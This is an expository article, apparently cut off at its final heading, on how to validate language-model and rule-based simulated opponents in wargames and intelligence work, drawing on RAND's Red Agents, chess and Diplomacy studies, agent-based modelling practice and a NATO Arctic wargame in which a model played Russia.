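# Validating AI-Played Opponents as Stand-Ins for Real Strategic Actors

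## What is an AI-played opponent, and what would make it a valid stand-in?

An AI-played opponent is an AI system, usually a language model working from written instructions, that makes the decisions of an adversary or another strategic actor in a game or test. Intelligence analysts, wargame designers and AI researchers use such systems where they would otherwise need a person to play a foreign president, a rival general staff or a negotiator. The real actor is the leader, government, institution or private person whose behaviour the system should reproduce. Validating the opponent means finding out how closely its behaviour matches the real actor's, and whether the match is close enough for the intended use.

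The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has one such system. *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times article from January that The Star reprinted, reports that the agency spent two years developing a tool that lets its analysts question virtual presidents and prime ministers of foreign countries. The analysts write profiles of leaders from spies' reports and public sources, partly to predict what those leaders will do, and the article says the chatbot now helps with that work. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had put it into use. The article gives no figure for how often the virtual leaders are right.

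Other coverage adds little. Nover, in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, noted that the agency had not disclosed the underlying technology, whether contractors took part, or how it protects the conversations. Neither account describes a test of the tool, though the agency may have run one in secret. Mulchandani did set one standard for the CIA's use of generative AI in general, saying in remarks that Fortune (2024) published that analysts must be able to mark with certainty where information comes from. That standard is harder to apply to a sentence from a virtual president, which may have no source document, than to a summary of documents. The agency has meanwhile grown more impatient to adopt AI. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said that it could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will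 take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

### How a language model makes a move

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. People also game disasters and political crises. The red team is the people or system that plays the adversary. Someone must also adjudicate, which means deciding the results of the players' moves, such as whether a convoy gets through. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, holds that a wargame requires human players, so a game that software plays from start to finish is strictly a simulation of a wargame.

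A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. In a stage called post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The model writes a reply by choosing one likely word after another, normally with some randomness, so the same request can produce different replies. A persona prompt is text that tells the model whom to play and what that actor wants, knows and fears.

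Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe Snow Globe, a system in which language models play wargames. For each move, the software gives the model the history of the game so far, the player's persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The model's reply is the move. Once every player has replied, without seeing the others' plans, the software prompts a model to combine the plans into a plausible account of what happened next, including some unexpected consequences. That account is added to the history, and the next turn begins. The opponent's decisions therefore draw only on the model's training text, the persona prompt and the record of the game, so information about the real actor can shape them only if someone has written it down.

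A persona can be as short as one sentence. In one Snow Globe scenario, the leaders of two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, contest a province. Hogan and Brennen gave each leader either a "dove" persona, which puts avoiding war above everything, or a "hawk" persona, which accepts war for the sake of national goals. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 when only Crimsonia's leader was a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. The persona changed the outcome, but the hawk prompts mention war as an acceptable means, so the result shows that the model follows its instructions, not that it resembles any real leader. Hogan and Brennen also warn against placing much trust in the raw frequencies.

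### What the opponent is for

People want simulated opponents for at least three reasons. An instructor wants a demanding partner for human players. A planner wants to explore what an adversary might do, including moves nobody on the staff has thought of. An intelligence analyst may want to predict what the adversary will do and estimate how likely each course of action is.

Training requires the least realism. *Assessing Gaming Simulation Validity for Training Traffic Controllers* (van Lankveld, Sehic and colleagues, 2016) starts from a list of criteria that the political scientist John Raser drew up in 1971. Raser asked whether a game feels real to its players, whether its structure and processes resemble the real system's, and whether it predicts what the real system will do. Later authors dropped prediction for games meant only for training. In the 2016 study, 22 Dutch rail traffic controllers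 worked a simulated rush hour at Utrecht station, with a future track layout that lacked 66 of the existing 250 switches. They rated the game's validity as medium to good, although it left out safety procedures and all communication with train drivers. These are participants' opinions about a railway game, but the same reasoning applies to AI-played opponents, so one used only for training need not predict what the real actor would do.

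Suppose a simulated admiral attacks the supply ships in every game. Officers who play against him learn to guard their supply ships, which is a sound lesson whatever the real admiral would do. But an analyst who concludes from the same games that the real admiral will almost certainly attack supply ships will be wrong if he is cautious and prefers to wait. The same simulated opponent can therefore be useful for training officers even if it is a poor basis for predicting what the real admiral will do.

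Exploration falls in between. A single run that turns up a serious and neglected option can justify the whole exercise, even if the option is unlikely, provided the real actor could take it and might have reason to. Rubel calls the knowledge that wargames yield "indicative", meaning that they point to possibilities and to potential links between cause and effect. In his view they can never truly predict, because too many accidents lie outside any decision-maker's control. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) urges similar caution about extrapolating from wargames that language models play. In *Validation problems in games and simulations*, Hermann (1967) had already argued that validation depends on purpose, drawing many of his examples from games about international politics. An opponent therefore needs more supporting evidence as people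 rely more heavily on its answers.

### Four kinds of validity

Suppose a country with a large navy blockades a smaller neighbour's main port, and analysts want to know how the neighbour's president will respond. They write a persona prompt for her, describe the blockade and run a language model a hundred times. In seventy runs, the simulated president sends merchant ships through under naval escort, with orders not to fire first. In most of the others, she appeals to allies and waits. What would make these results a good answer to the analysts' question?

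Face validity means that the behaviour looks right to people who know the real actor. For example, two former ambassadors read the transcripts, recognise the president's bluntness and her distrust of mediators, and agree that she would probably send the escorts. This check is quick and catches obvious errors, such as a president who invokes an alliance her country never joined. But the ambassadors may share the public image of her that went into the prompt and the training text. Much of the research uses no other kind of check. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that simulate societies with language models and found that 15 relied on subjective judgement alone.

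Criterion validity means that the behaviour matches an outside measure, such as the recorded choices of real people. The analysts could give the same briefing to forty officials who have served in governments like hers. If only twelve choose the escort, the model's seventy per cent is far from the officials' thirty per cent, even if the transcripts sound like her. A relevant measure is hard to find for a particular actor, because the officials' choices may not match the president's. Researchers who simulate ordinary people can find one more easily. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares simulated users with what the actual users did, because plausibility ratings can miss whether a model reproduces individual behaviour.

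Predictive validity means that the simulation matches real decisions that were not used to build it. If the analysts seal their forecast before the president decides, and she then sends the escorts as predicted, the result is encouraging. But one success cannot show whether the right probability was fifty, seventy or ninety per cent, and a crude rule such as "leaders avoid both surrender and war" would have done equally well. Past crises provide more cases, but a model may do well on them because its training data included how they ended, a problem called training-data leakage.

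Process validity means that the simulation reaches its decisions by steps like those of the real actor. Suppose the real president is thinking mainly about her fuel reserves and about a coalition partner who will bring down the government if she backs away. The model may have chosen the escort because the briefing mentions warships, or because an escort looks like a safe middle option. Analysts can test this by changing the facts. If they cut the fuel reserve from sixty days to ten and the simulated president responds exactly as before, her decision does not depend on fuel, even if the model's stated reasons mention it. Those reasons are further output from the same model, so they are not independent evidence of how it decided. Older simulations had rules that a critic could read line by line. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that a language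 model's decision mechanism lies in numerical weights, which nobody can inspect in that way.

Process matters most when the analysts ask about a situation without precedent. If they ask how the president would respond to an offer of fuel from the blockading navy in exchange for a naval base, they have no earlier choice to compare the answer with. Their only reason to trust it is that the model weighs things roughly as she does. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) criticises many simulation studies for treating believable agents as a justification for exploring unknown scenarios, where the plausibility of the mechanism matters instead.

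### Why strategic actors are hard to check

The president in the example may face only one blockade in her career. In chess, by contrast, the website Lichess alone had recorded over a billion games by 2020, with every move and each player's skill rating. A researcher can test whether a program plays like a mid-level amateur on half a million positions. No comparable record exists for heads of government, and their few crisis decisions differ so much that pooling them is questionable.

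Much of the record is also hidden. Martin, a CIA counterintelligence analyst using a pen name, writes in *AI and expertise* that a US policymaker cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations, which is why intelligence services recruit sources who have access to them. Outsiders get partial information late, and leaders have good reason to mislead them. This most affects checks on process, which require knowing how the real actor reached a decision.

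Rubel takes the term "strategic indeterminacy" from the wargaming scholar John Hanley for situations in which two or more players choose independently and their choices together determine the result. The president's answer to the blockade depends on what she expects the blockading admiral to do next, and his plans depend on what he expects of her. If the analysts' government acts on their forecast, for example by sending a warship, it changes the situation they were forecasting, so a wrong forecast is then weak evidence about the model. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, RAND wargamers Worman and Rooney add that even an expert human team emulating an adversary is not the adversary, and that replacing the team with a machine adds another source of divergence. They accept AI for well-studied problems where other methods can check the results, but warn that using it to impersonate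 an enemy decision-maker risks "a dangerous mirage of knowledge".

Actors also change. A president in her tenth year has different advisers than she started with and has drawn lessons from the last crisis, so a model that fits her early decisions may not fit her current ones.

Some of the most important choices an AI-played opponent can make have no real counterpart to compare them with. No nuclear-armed state has ever used a nuclear weapon against another. Leaders have held back in past crises, which is a reason to doubt an AI opponent that uses nuclear weapons in every game, but no past case can show whether a simulated leader crosses the nuclear threshold at the right point or for the right reasons.

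### Playing well and playing like the real actor

According to Rubel, wargaming rests on a basic but tacit assumption that players make the best decisions they can and try to win. That assumption is sensible for a game, but a stand-in must also reproduce the real actor's misjudgements.

Chess allows a clean measurement of the difference between playing well and playing like a person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how often chess programs pick the move that a human player made. Stockfish, which is far stronger than any person, matched human moves 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, reached at most 46 per cent. Maia, a network with a similar design that learned from human games instead, passed 52 per cent. Letting Maia look ahead through possible moves, a technique crucial to the strength of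 programs like Leela, lowered its match with human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted the moves of nearly all players, including weak ones, better than its handicapped versions did, so weaker programs are not necessarily more human. Strength and likeness are separate scales, and we can infer little about one from a change in the other. Likeness is limited even with abundant data. The best successor to Maia, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*, matches only 57.1 per cent of human moves on another set of games.

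Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain and fight over a map of Europe, is closer to the situations that interest strategists. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, recount that an earlier program, DORA, taught itself without human examples and became superhuman in a two-player version, yet did badly in the full game among players that behaved like people. Their remedy was to charge the program for straying from human habits. It maximises

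ũ(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where π is the program's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks each move, u is the expected reward, τ is a policy learned by imitating human games, and D measures how far π departs from τ. The number λ sets the price of departing. A large λ keeps play close to the human pattern and a small one lets the program chase the reward.

The researchers entered two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament alongside other programs, with one program and six people in each game. The two versions had the best average scores of all participants who played more than two games. One program can therefore both play well and resemble human players. But Diplodocus uses a range of λ values to predict the other players' moves and a low one to choose its own, so the settings that best describe people differ from those that best beat them.

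Language models show a milder form of the same tension. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predict the responses of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Post-training made the predictions worse in nearly every comparison. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. Within one family, Qwen, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations. These effects are small, and laboratory volunteers are in a very different situation from leaders making cabinet decisions. The direction is still a problem for anyone building an opponent, because post-trained models are the easiest to instruct with a persona prompt.

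In games that run over many turns, the gap can be much larger. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes a "solver", which looks for the best move, from a "sampler", which behaves as people plausibly would, and tests language models as samplers in simulated negotiations over regulation. Five agents bargain for up to fifteen turns, after which an authority decides whatever remains open. The agents failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs without structured notes. Switching on the models' built-in reasoning did not change how the runs ended, though it made some of the bargaining look far more lifelike. In one scenario, agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 softened their positions in 93 per cent of runs, and no two runs followed the same path, but all fifteen ended without a deal.

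Players lost little by holding out in this design, since the authority would settle matters anyway, and Andric had no human players to compare with. But simple hand-coded agents that followed textbook concession strategies reached agreement in most runs under the same rules. The language models did too once they kept a short private ledger of concessions and open issues. With the ledger, the two main model families agreed in 84 of 90 runs, a rate Andric considers implausibly high.

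## How were simulated opponents and agent-based models validated before language models?

Analysts were replacing human wargame players with programs decades before language models existed. Early attempts by the US military made play more "rational", but they also led to more nuclear use than games between people. It was hard to tell whether this was a flaw in the programs, because there was no real nuclear war to compare the games with. The people who built simulated opponents had to find other reasons to trust them. Social scientists who simulate whole populations faced a similar problem, though they usually had more data.

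### Why some early games went nuclear

Two games from the 1950s suggest a reason for the extra nuclear use, although both had human players. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargaming at the US Air Force-funded research institute RAND Corporation, recounts how two RAND divisions each built a "Cold War Game".

The mathematicians wanted a formal model that could test strategies. Their players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies, and fixed rules determined what each move did. The rules set the losses from a hydrogen-bomb attack at 50 per cent of the target's capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, thought that expert judgement belonged in the design of the game, and that a person playing it acted as "something like an analogue computer". In one game the United States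 and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who represented an artificial Middle East, then occupied both. The final round covered about two simulated years and ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists considered this ridiculous and built a rival game. Specialists on each region played the governments and could try any move the referees found reasonable. A committee playing "Nature" added famines, deaths and other events outside any government's control. Most teams had to do what they judged their government would do, while the American team could choose whatever strategy it thought best, so the designers already distinguished playing like the real actor from playing well. They ran the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. One participant recalled a "sense of crushing responsibility" that made even advocates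 of bold policies cautious. The format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where players used nuclear weapons in 2 of 26 games between 1958 and 1972.

The history attributes the difference to realism, saying that a detailed political setting made players feel the weight of their decisions and a table of percentages did not. The same explanation would fit computer players, because nothing in a program discourages nuclear war unless its designer writes a penalty into the rules. But the evidence is thin, since the two RAND games differed in their players, rules and pace, and each ran only a few times. The history also concedes that the mathematicians' players may have been testing the limits of the game or not taking it seriously. The restraint in the second game does not prove that it was accurate either, since its players could have been more cautious than real leaders would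 be in a war that was going badly.

### The RAND Red Agents

RAND took up automated opponents on a much larger scale after 1978, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised American strategic analysis. *Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar, 1985) explains the complaint. Wargames with human teams were rich in political detail, but nobody could repeat them. A different team would respond differently to the same scenario, and a team that replayed a game with one fact changed already knew how the first version had gone. Computer models of combat gave repeatable results but left out politics and behaviour.

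The RAND Strategy Assessment Center tried to combine the two by replacing the human teams with programs. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent for the United States and a third agent for other countries, while a combat model called the Force Agent calculated the results. People could still take over any position. Bennett and Davis (1984) reported in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that combining humans and machines effectively had proved very challenging. Another reason for using programs was that wargame organisers could rarely find enough Soviet specialists to play Red.

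Each agent contained programs that represented successive levels of command. The national-level program selected a war plan. Lower-level programs carried it out and requested guidance when events contradicted the plan's assumptions.

*A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes how to build the national-level models. An analyst began with an "image", a mental picture of one possible Soviet leadership. The team called each Soviet version an "Ivan" and each American version a "Sam".

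To sharpen the image, the analyst first limited the problem to a class of scenarios, such as wars that begin with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia. The analyst then wrote a short essay on this Ivan's world view, grand strategy, values and temperament, and filled in a checklist that required specific answers on matters such as his willingness to use nuclear weapons and his perception of the United States. Next, the analyst sketched decision trees of what Ivan would be considering at important moments and made a matrix of the escalations and de-escalations he was most likely to entertain. Finally, the analyst wrote down the principles that seemed to underlie these answers. Davis and colleagues advised doing all this quickly. The real test of whether the image was coherent was trying to write a program from it afterwards.

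The program consisted of many explicit rules in the form "if this condition holds, then make this judgement or decision". For example, a particular Ivan had a rule for treating NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe. The program had no concept of warning without such a rule. Other rules condensed details into broader judgements. Troop positions and losses determined the state of the ground war, which in turn helped determine the overall "status". The program weighed that status together with "prospects" and "risks". Two Ivans could assess the same battlefield differently because their rules set different thresholds between acceptable and high risk.

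The program first assessed the situation, updated its assumptions about the opponent and projected what would happen if it stayed on course. It then chose how far to escalate, what to aim for and which prepared war plan to use. Before acting, it tested the plan in a "look-ahead", a simulated game within the game against its own model of the United States. If the plan failed, the program moved to the next one on a ranked list. Davis and colleagues describe a cautious, incremental Ivan that invades Iran and runs into American forces. It would probably look for a quick conventional victory, but if every look-ahead predicted failure, it would settle for partial gains and not widen the war.

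An agent's model of its opponent could be wrong. A version of Ivan that expected a docile Sam could revise that view after meeting resistance, as Shukiar notes, or could overreact and assume Sam was more extreme than he was. This let the designers reproduce misjudgement as well as skill. *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022) still recommends that AI help players understand adversaries who act on uncertain and mistaken beliefs.

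After a run, the analyst read the program's explanation of its decision. The rules were written in near-English, so a specialist with modest programming knowledge could find and change the one behind a surprising move. *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) had already attributed much of the method's power to rules that users could see and vary. A failed look-ahead could also expose a mistake that was obvious in hindsight, such as a plan that needed forces already fighting elsewhere. The analyst corrected the rules and reran the program, and could then repeat the exercise with a rival image.

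RAND built several Ivans because nobody knew which image of the Soviet Union was right. Specialists who disagreed could each write down their own version and see where the rules diverged, instead of settling on a compromise that none of them believed in. Two people arguing about whether Moscow would use nuclear weapons might find that they agreed on how it would respond to a given situation and disagreed only about how likely that situation was. A planner could also check whether a strategy worked against both a cautious Ivan and a reckless one. But the method does not supply probabilities. Three of four Ivans escalating does not mean a 75 per cent chance of escalation, because the analysts chose which four to build.

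### How RAND judged its own agents

Davis and colleagues ruled out validating their models in the ordinary sense because there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower war. Their models also covered none of the types of crisis that had occurred since 1945 except the Cuban missile crisis. They could not consult people whose judgments had been proved right, either. Davis (1988), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, described the field as having no acknowledged experts or experimental data.

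They proposed five tests instead. The programs should work properly and explain themselves. They should usually perform as well as experienced human teams, consider the variables that people with high-level policy experience think important, and decide in a style that reviewers find comfortable and reasonably realistic. Using the programs should also help analysts reason better and see which assumptions they disagree about.

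By April 1986, the team judged that the prototypes ran coherently and already passed the last three tests. It based this on demonstrations, small discussion games with experienced participants, and observation of government wargames, and called its conclusions "unabashedly subjective". It had not yet run a rigorous experiment comparing the models' decisions with those of human teams. The evidence amounted to face validity and a decision process that anyone could examine, which is less than criterion or predictive validity. However, Davis and colleagues wanted an aid for analysts who could overrule it, and their tests suit that purpose.

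Three years later, Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, concluded that working with the models was valuable and had enormous, even revolutionary, potential. In a study of flexible response, NATO's policy of meeting an attack at whatever level seemed appropriate, he found that the rigour modelling required could change basic perceptions about escalation. In a study of war in central Europe, the choice of Soviet strategy was critical to the results, yet most combat simulations hid that choice in a fixed script. Both examples concern what analysts learned by varying the opponent, and neither shows that any Ivan predicted what Soviet leaders would do.

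### How modellers test agent-based models

An agent-based model simulates many individual decision-makers who follow rules and affect one another, so researchers can see what pattern emerges. In the classic example, Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, simulated households move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Sharply divided neighbourhoods can result even if every household would accept a mixed one. Modellers say such a model has operational validity if its output is accurate enough for its purpose.

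A team might model 500 merchant captains who decide each day whether to sail through a blockaded strait. Each captain weighs the risk of attack, the pay and what other captains are doing.

The team starts by checking the code, which modellers call verification. They check, for example, that a captain who tolerates no risk never sails and that no captain can react to an attack before it happens. These basic checks matter because, as Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recall in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, other researchers could almost never replicate older agent-based models, and some published findings turned out to be software bugs. Verification does not show whether the theory behind the code is true.

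The team next calibrates the model. If real traffic fell by 40 per cent in the first month, the team adjusts the captains' tolerance for risk until simulated traffic falls by the same amount. That match is not evidence for the model, because the team adjusted the model to produce it. A model with many adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. Larooij and Törnberg quote the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth.

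Testing the model requires data that the team did not use to calibrate it. The team could calibrate the model on the first month of traffic, fix every setting, and compare its predictions with traffic in the second and third months. If the team then adjusts the model in response to the result and tests it again, the later months become calibration data too.

A wrong model can also match total traffic by accident, so the team can test it against several patterns at once, such as how far traffic falls, which countries' ships leave first and whether the remaining captains form convoys. Ecologists call this pattern-oriented modelling. Tuning can often make a false rule reproduce one pattern, but matching several unrelated patterns with the same settings is much harder.

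Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions and seeing how far the results move. For example, traffic might collapse if captains tolerate a 3 per cent risk of attack but barely change if they tolerate 4 per cent. Nobody knows real captains' tolerance that precisely, so a firm prediction would be unjustified. The number of runs grows quickly as more assumptions are tested together. Trying ten values of one assumption takes ten sets of runs, while trying every combination takes a hundred for two assumptions and a thousand for three.

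Finally, a second team can build its own model from a written description of the first. If the two models disagree, the result may depend on a bug or on a detail the description left out. Agreement makes a coding error a less likely explanation for the result, but both teams may have accepted the same false assumption, for example that captains make their own decisions when their insurers make those decisions for them.

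### When two opponents fit the same record

Even a model that passes several of these tests may have the wrong explanation. Suppose a government has been through eight crises with its neighbour. It escalated in the four where it was militarily stronger and had just been publicly humiliated, and it held back in the four where it was weaker and had not been humiliated. One analyst writes a Red Agent that escalates only when it is stronger, and another writes one that escalates only when it has been humiliated. Both agents match all eight crises, but if the neighbour humiliated the government while it was weaker, the first would hold back and the second would escalate.

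| Situation | What the government did | Agent that escalates when stronger | Agent that escalates when humiliated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger and humiliated (four crises) | Escalated | Escalates | Escalates |
| Weaker and not humiliated (four crises) | Held back | Holds back | Holds back |
| Weaker and humiliated (new crisis) | Not yet known | Holds back | Escalates |

Both agents have a perfect record and they give opposite forecasts. Holding back data does not help, because if the analysts build the agents on six crises and test them on the other two, both pass again. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs, gives the same answer. Write S for the strength rule and H for the humiliation rule:

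P(H | record) / P(S | record) = [P(record | H) / P(record | S)] × [P(H) / P(S)]

Both rules predict the record with certainty, so the bracketed fraction for the record equals 1. The odds between the rules are therefore the same after eight crises as before the first.

The record also fits a rule that the government escalates only when it is both stronger and humiliated, and a rule that it escalates when it is either. With k yes-or-no conditions, there are 2^k possible situations. If the record covers m of them and the government always acted the same way in the same situation, 2^(2^k − m) different rules fit it perfectly. Here k and m are both 2, so four rules fit. With five conditions and a record that covers eight situations, more than 16 million rules fit. Most would be absurd, but excluding them takes judgement about the actor because they all match the record.

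It would help to find a case in which only one of the two factors, strength or humiliation, was present, perhaps a minor border incident that nobody had counted as a crisis. Evidence about how the decision was made could also help, such as cabinet minutes in which ministers discuss the insult and never mention the military balance. Sensitivity analysis would at least reveal the problem. If analysts switch humiliation on and off and only one agent changes its decision, they learn that their forecast depends on whether humiliation drives the decision, which they have not established. RAND's practice of keeping rival Ivans was a sensible response, because analysts could report both forecasts and look for a policy that did tolerably well under either.

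### What changed when language models arrived

Larooij and Törnberg examined how researchers validate social simulations in which language models play the people. They found 209 papers by searching the Scopus database on 27 March 2025, and looked for more by following up references. They kept 35 studies that used several interacting language-model agents and aimed to reproduce human social behaviour, and excluded papers about completing tasks and papers that only offered software.

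Larooij and Törnberg then recorded each study's main validation method or methods. Fourteen studies compared their results loosely with well-known social patterns, such as the formation of echo chambers. Twelve relied on the judgement of experts, paid online workers or other language models, and another twelve compared the simulation with data from real people. Two mainly compared the simulation with other models, and one mainly checked its internal consistency. Subjective assessment was the main method in 22 of the 35 studies, including 15 that used nothing else. Most studies reported a single run, despite the randomness in the models' replies.

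Roughly half of the studies objectively compared the model with something outside it, an improvement on older agent-based models, for which this was less common. But researchers often compared the wrong thing. For example, a realistic writing style in simulated posts is little evidence that a simulation correctly shows how a platform's algorithm affects what people share. Closer comparisons tended to reveal differences that a casual reader would miss. In one simulation of Reddit, agents followed early likes and dislikes more strongly than people do. A single coder classified all the studies. The search ended in March 2025, so the counts are best read as describing the field's early years.

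Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make validation harder, partly because they lack readable rules. The models may also replace the members of a group with exaggerated stereotypes. Training-data leakage particularly threatens the most popular validation method, comparison with well-known social patterns, because the model was probably trained on research describing those patterns. For example, a simulated echo chamber may be an imitation of papers about echo chambers. Models can also behave erratically when a scenario differs greatly from anything in their training text, which is a problem for wargames about unprecedented events.

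Cost adds to the difficulty. Larooij and Törnberg consider a modest simulation in which 100 agents each have ten interactions per step for 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000, though the review mistakenly gives the larger figure as half a million. Wargames usually have far fewer players, so repeated runs of an AI-played opponent should cost much less.

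Calibration has also changed. Nearly all the studies used off-the-shelf models and adjusted only the prompt, usually to make the agents seem more believable. This improves face validity but doesn't bring the agents closer to any measured behaviour.

Advocates of language models argue that they remove the need to write behaviour rules by hand, which critics of agent-based models had long complained were crude and reflected little more than the modeller's intuition. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that language models can in many respects serve as ready-made models of human behaviour. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists flexible behaviour, natural language and human-like reasoning among the advantages that researchers claim. Simulation specialists have mixed feelings. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) worry about the new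 agents but also see productive uses for them.

A Red Agent could not respond sensibly to a situation its authors had not foreseen, and covering even one family of wars took a very large number of rules. A language model can respond at once to a coup, a forged telegram or an offer of fuel in exchange for a naval base. But its response still rests on assumptions about how the actor behaves. These now come from the training text, the post-training and the prompt, where they are harder to find. RAND's social scientists made a similar objection in the 1950s, when they told the mathematicians that a formal model hides judgement without eliminating it.

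Each Ivan began as an essay on a Soviet leadership's world view, values and temperament, much like a modern persona prompt. RAND's analysts then had to turn the essay into rules, which exposed vague or contradictory ideas about Soviet leaders because the program could not run on them. A language model will act on the essay as written and fill any gaps without flagging them. Its users can still write rival personas, as RAND did.

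## If experts find the opponent convincing, what does that show?

In November 2025 the National Security Institute, a policy centre at George Mason University's law school, ran a wargame to test whether an off-the-shelf language model could play Russia. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve allied countries played NATO. Wolfe (2026) explains in *Playing the Adversary* that the institute relied on experts to judge whether the model's behaviour was plausible, instead of comparing it with the behaviour of real Russian adversaries or of officials playing them.

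*Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations* (Goerger, 2003) reported that face validation by subject specialists was the most common test of the US military's models of human behaviour. Typically, a specialist gave the model orders, varied the situation and judged whether its reactions looked realistic enough. Availability often influenced the choice of specialist, few specialists received any training for the task, and agencies applied different criteria.

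### How the simulated Russia made decisions

The game began with a Russian drilling platform anchored near the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard, in a zone where Norway controls the sea's resources. Warships from Russia's Northern Fleet escorted the platform. NATO had to work out whether this was a commercial venture or a military encroachment. After simultaneous opening moves, the two sides played four more turns. The NATO players had thirty minutes per turn to reach a majority decision. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, though any country could still act alone.

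The institute wrote a prompt for the model, which Wolfe identifies as ChatGPT 4.0. It gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, including the defence and foreign ministries and two intelligence services, with the largest weight for Putin's regime. It also set an escalation penalty, which averaged three risks:

penalty = (risk of NATO retaliation + risk of Chinese disapproval + risk of domestic instability) / 3

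Averaging the three risks can give very different moves the same penalty. If each risk runs from 0 to 1, a move that is almost certain to bring NATO retaliation (0.9) but leaves China and the Russian public indifferent (0 and 0) has a penalty of 0.3. So does a move with a mild risk of 0.3 on all three counts. Probably no government would treat those two moves as equally dangerous.

The weights could change during play. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1, and if diplomatic backlash grew, the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1. Each turn, the model had to take all this into account and issue one national decision, which could contain several actions. It also gave a two- or three-sentence rationale and one line on each institution's position. A gamemaster checked the output for obvious errors but did not rewrite it.

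These weights were instructions to a language model, which may follow them closely, loosely or hardly at all, whereas RAND's Ivans used coded rules.

In one exchange, Norway tried to board and inspect the platform. The simulated Russia sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested formally to the UN Security Council and immediately banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations to deter another attempt. Some of the NATO players wanted to keep pressing, while others urged restraint because they feared losing the public argument.

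### What the experts recognised and what they missed

After the game, the attachés and four Russia specialists who had not played (Glenn Corn, Mark Katz, Scott Cullinane and Eric Shiraev) gave feedback. Both groups recognised the style of pressure. The simulated Russia combined legal claims, economic leverage, propaganda and military signals, all below the threshold of open war. It sent untraceable unmanned vehicles to look for weak points in undersea cables, and described its overt naval moves as protection for civilian research or maritime safety.

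The experts also found much missing from the simulated Russia. It never made a nuclear threat, acted disproportionately, or used direct, coercive messages between heads of state or the provocative personal signalling that the experts associate with Putin. One specialist called it logical and measured, and added that these qualities are not always linked to the Kremlin. Another said that real Russian escalation often resembles a repeated game of chicken. The simulated ministries also coordinated perfectly every turn, whereas real Russian operations suffer from supply bottlenecks, corruption and bad information passing up the chain of command. The prompt had left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

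Some players thought the pressure rose step by step whatever NATO did. Wolfe agrees that the adjustments of 0.1 were too small to change the behaviour much. At one point the simulated Russia proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which seemed to serve no particular Russian aim.

The simulated Russia also made plain factual errors. In the first turn it offered Poland preferential terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. Later it declared a "Scientific Safety Zone", citing the 1974 SOLAS Convention, a treaty on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the treaty does not provide for such zones. The gamemaster had missed both errors.

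It is hard to judge whether the treaty claim was realistic. Wolfe lists it among the errors, but elsewhere, apparently describing the same episode, credits the simulated Russia with inventing a legal framework that forced NATO to debate how to respond. A real government might well cite a treaty falsely on purpose. An expert who already finds the opponent convincing can therefore read a mistake as a deliberate tactic, and can't tell from the transcript alone which it was.

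Specific objections like the attaché's are the most useful product of the exercise, and they are much easier to interpret than general approval. Anyone can check the attaché's objection against the treaty, and it holds no matter how many other people found the game realistic.

### Why the approval is weak evidence

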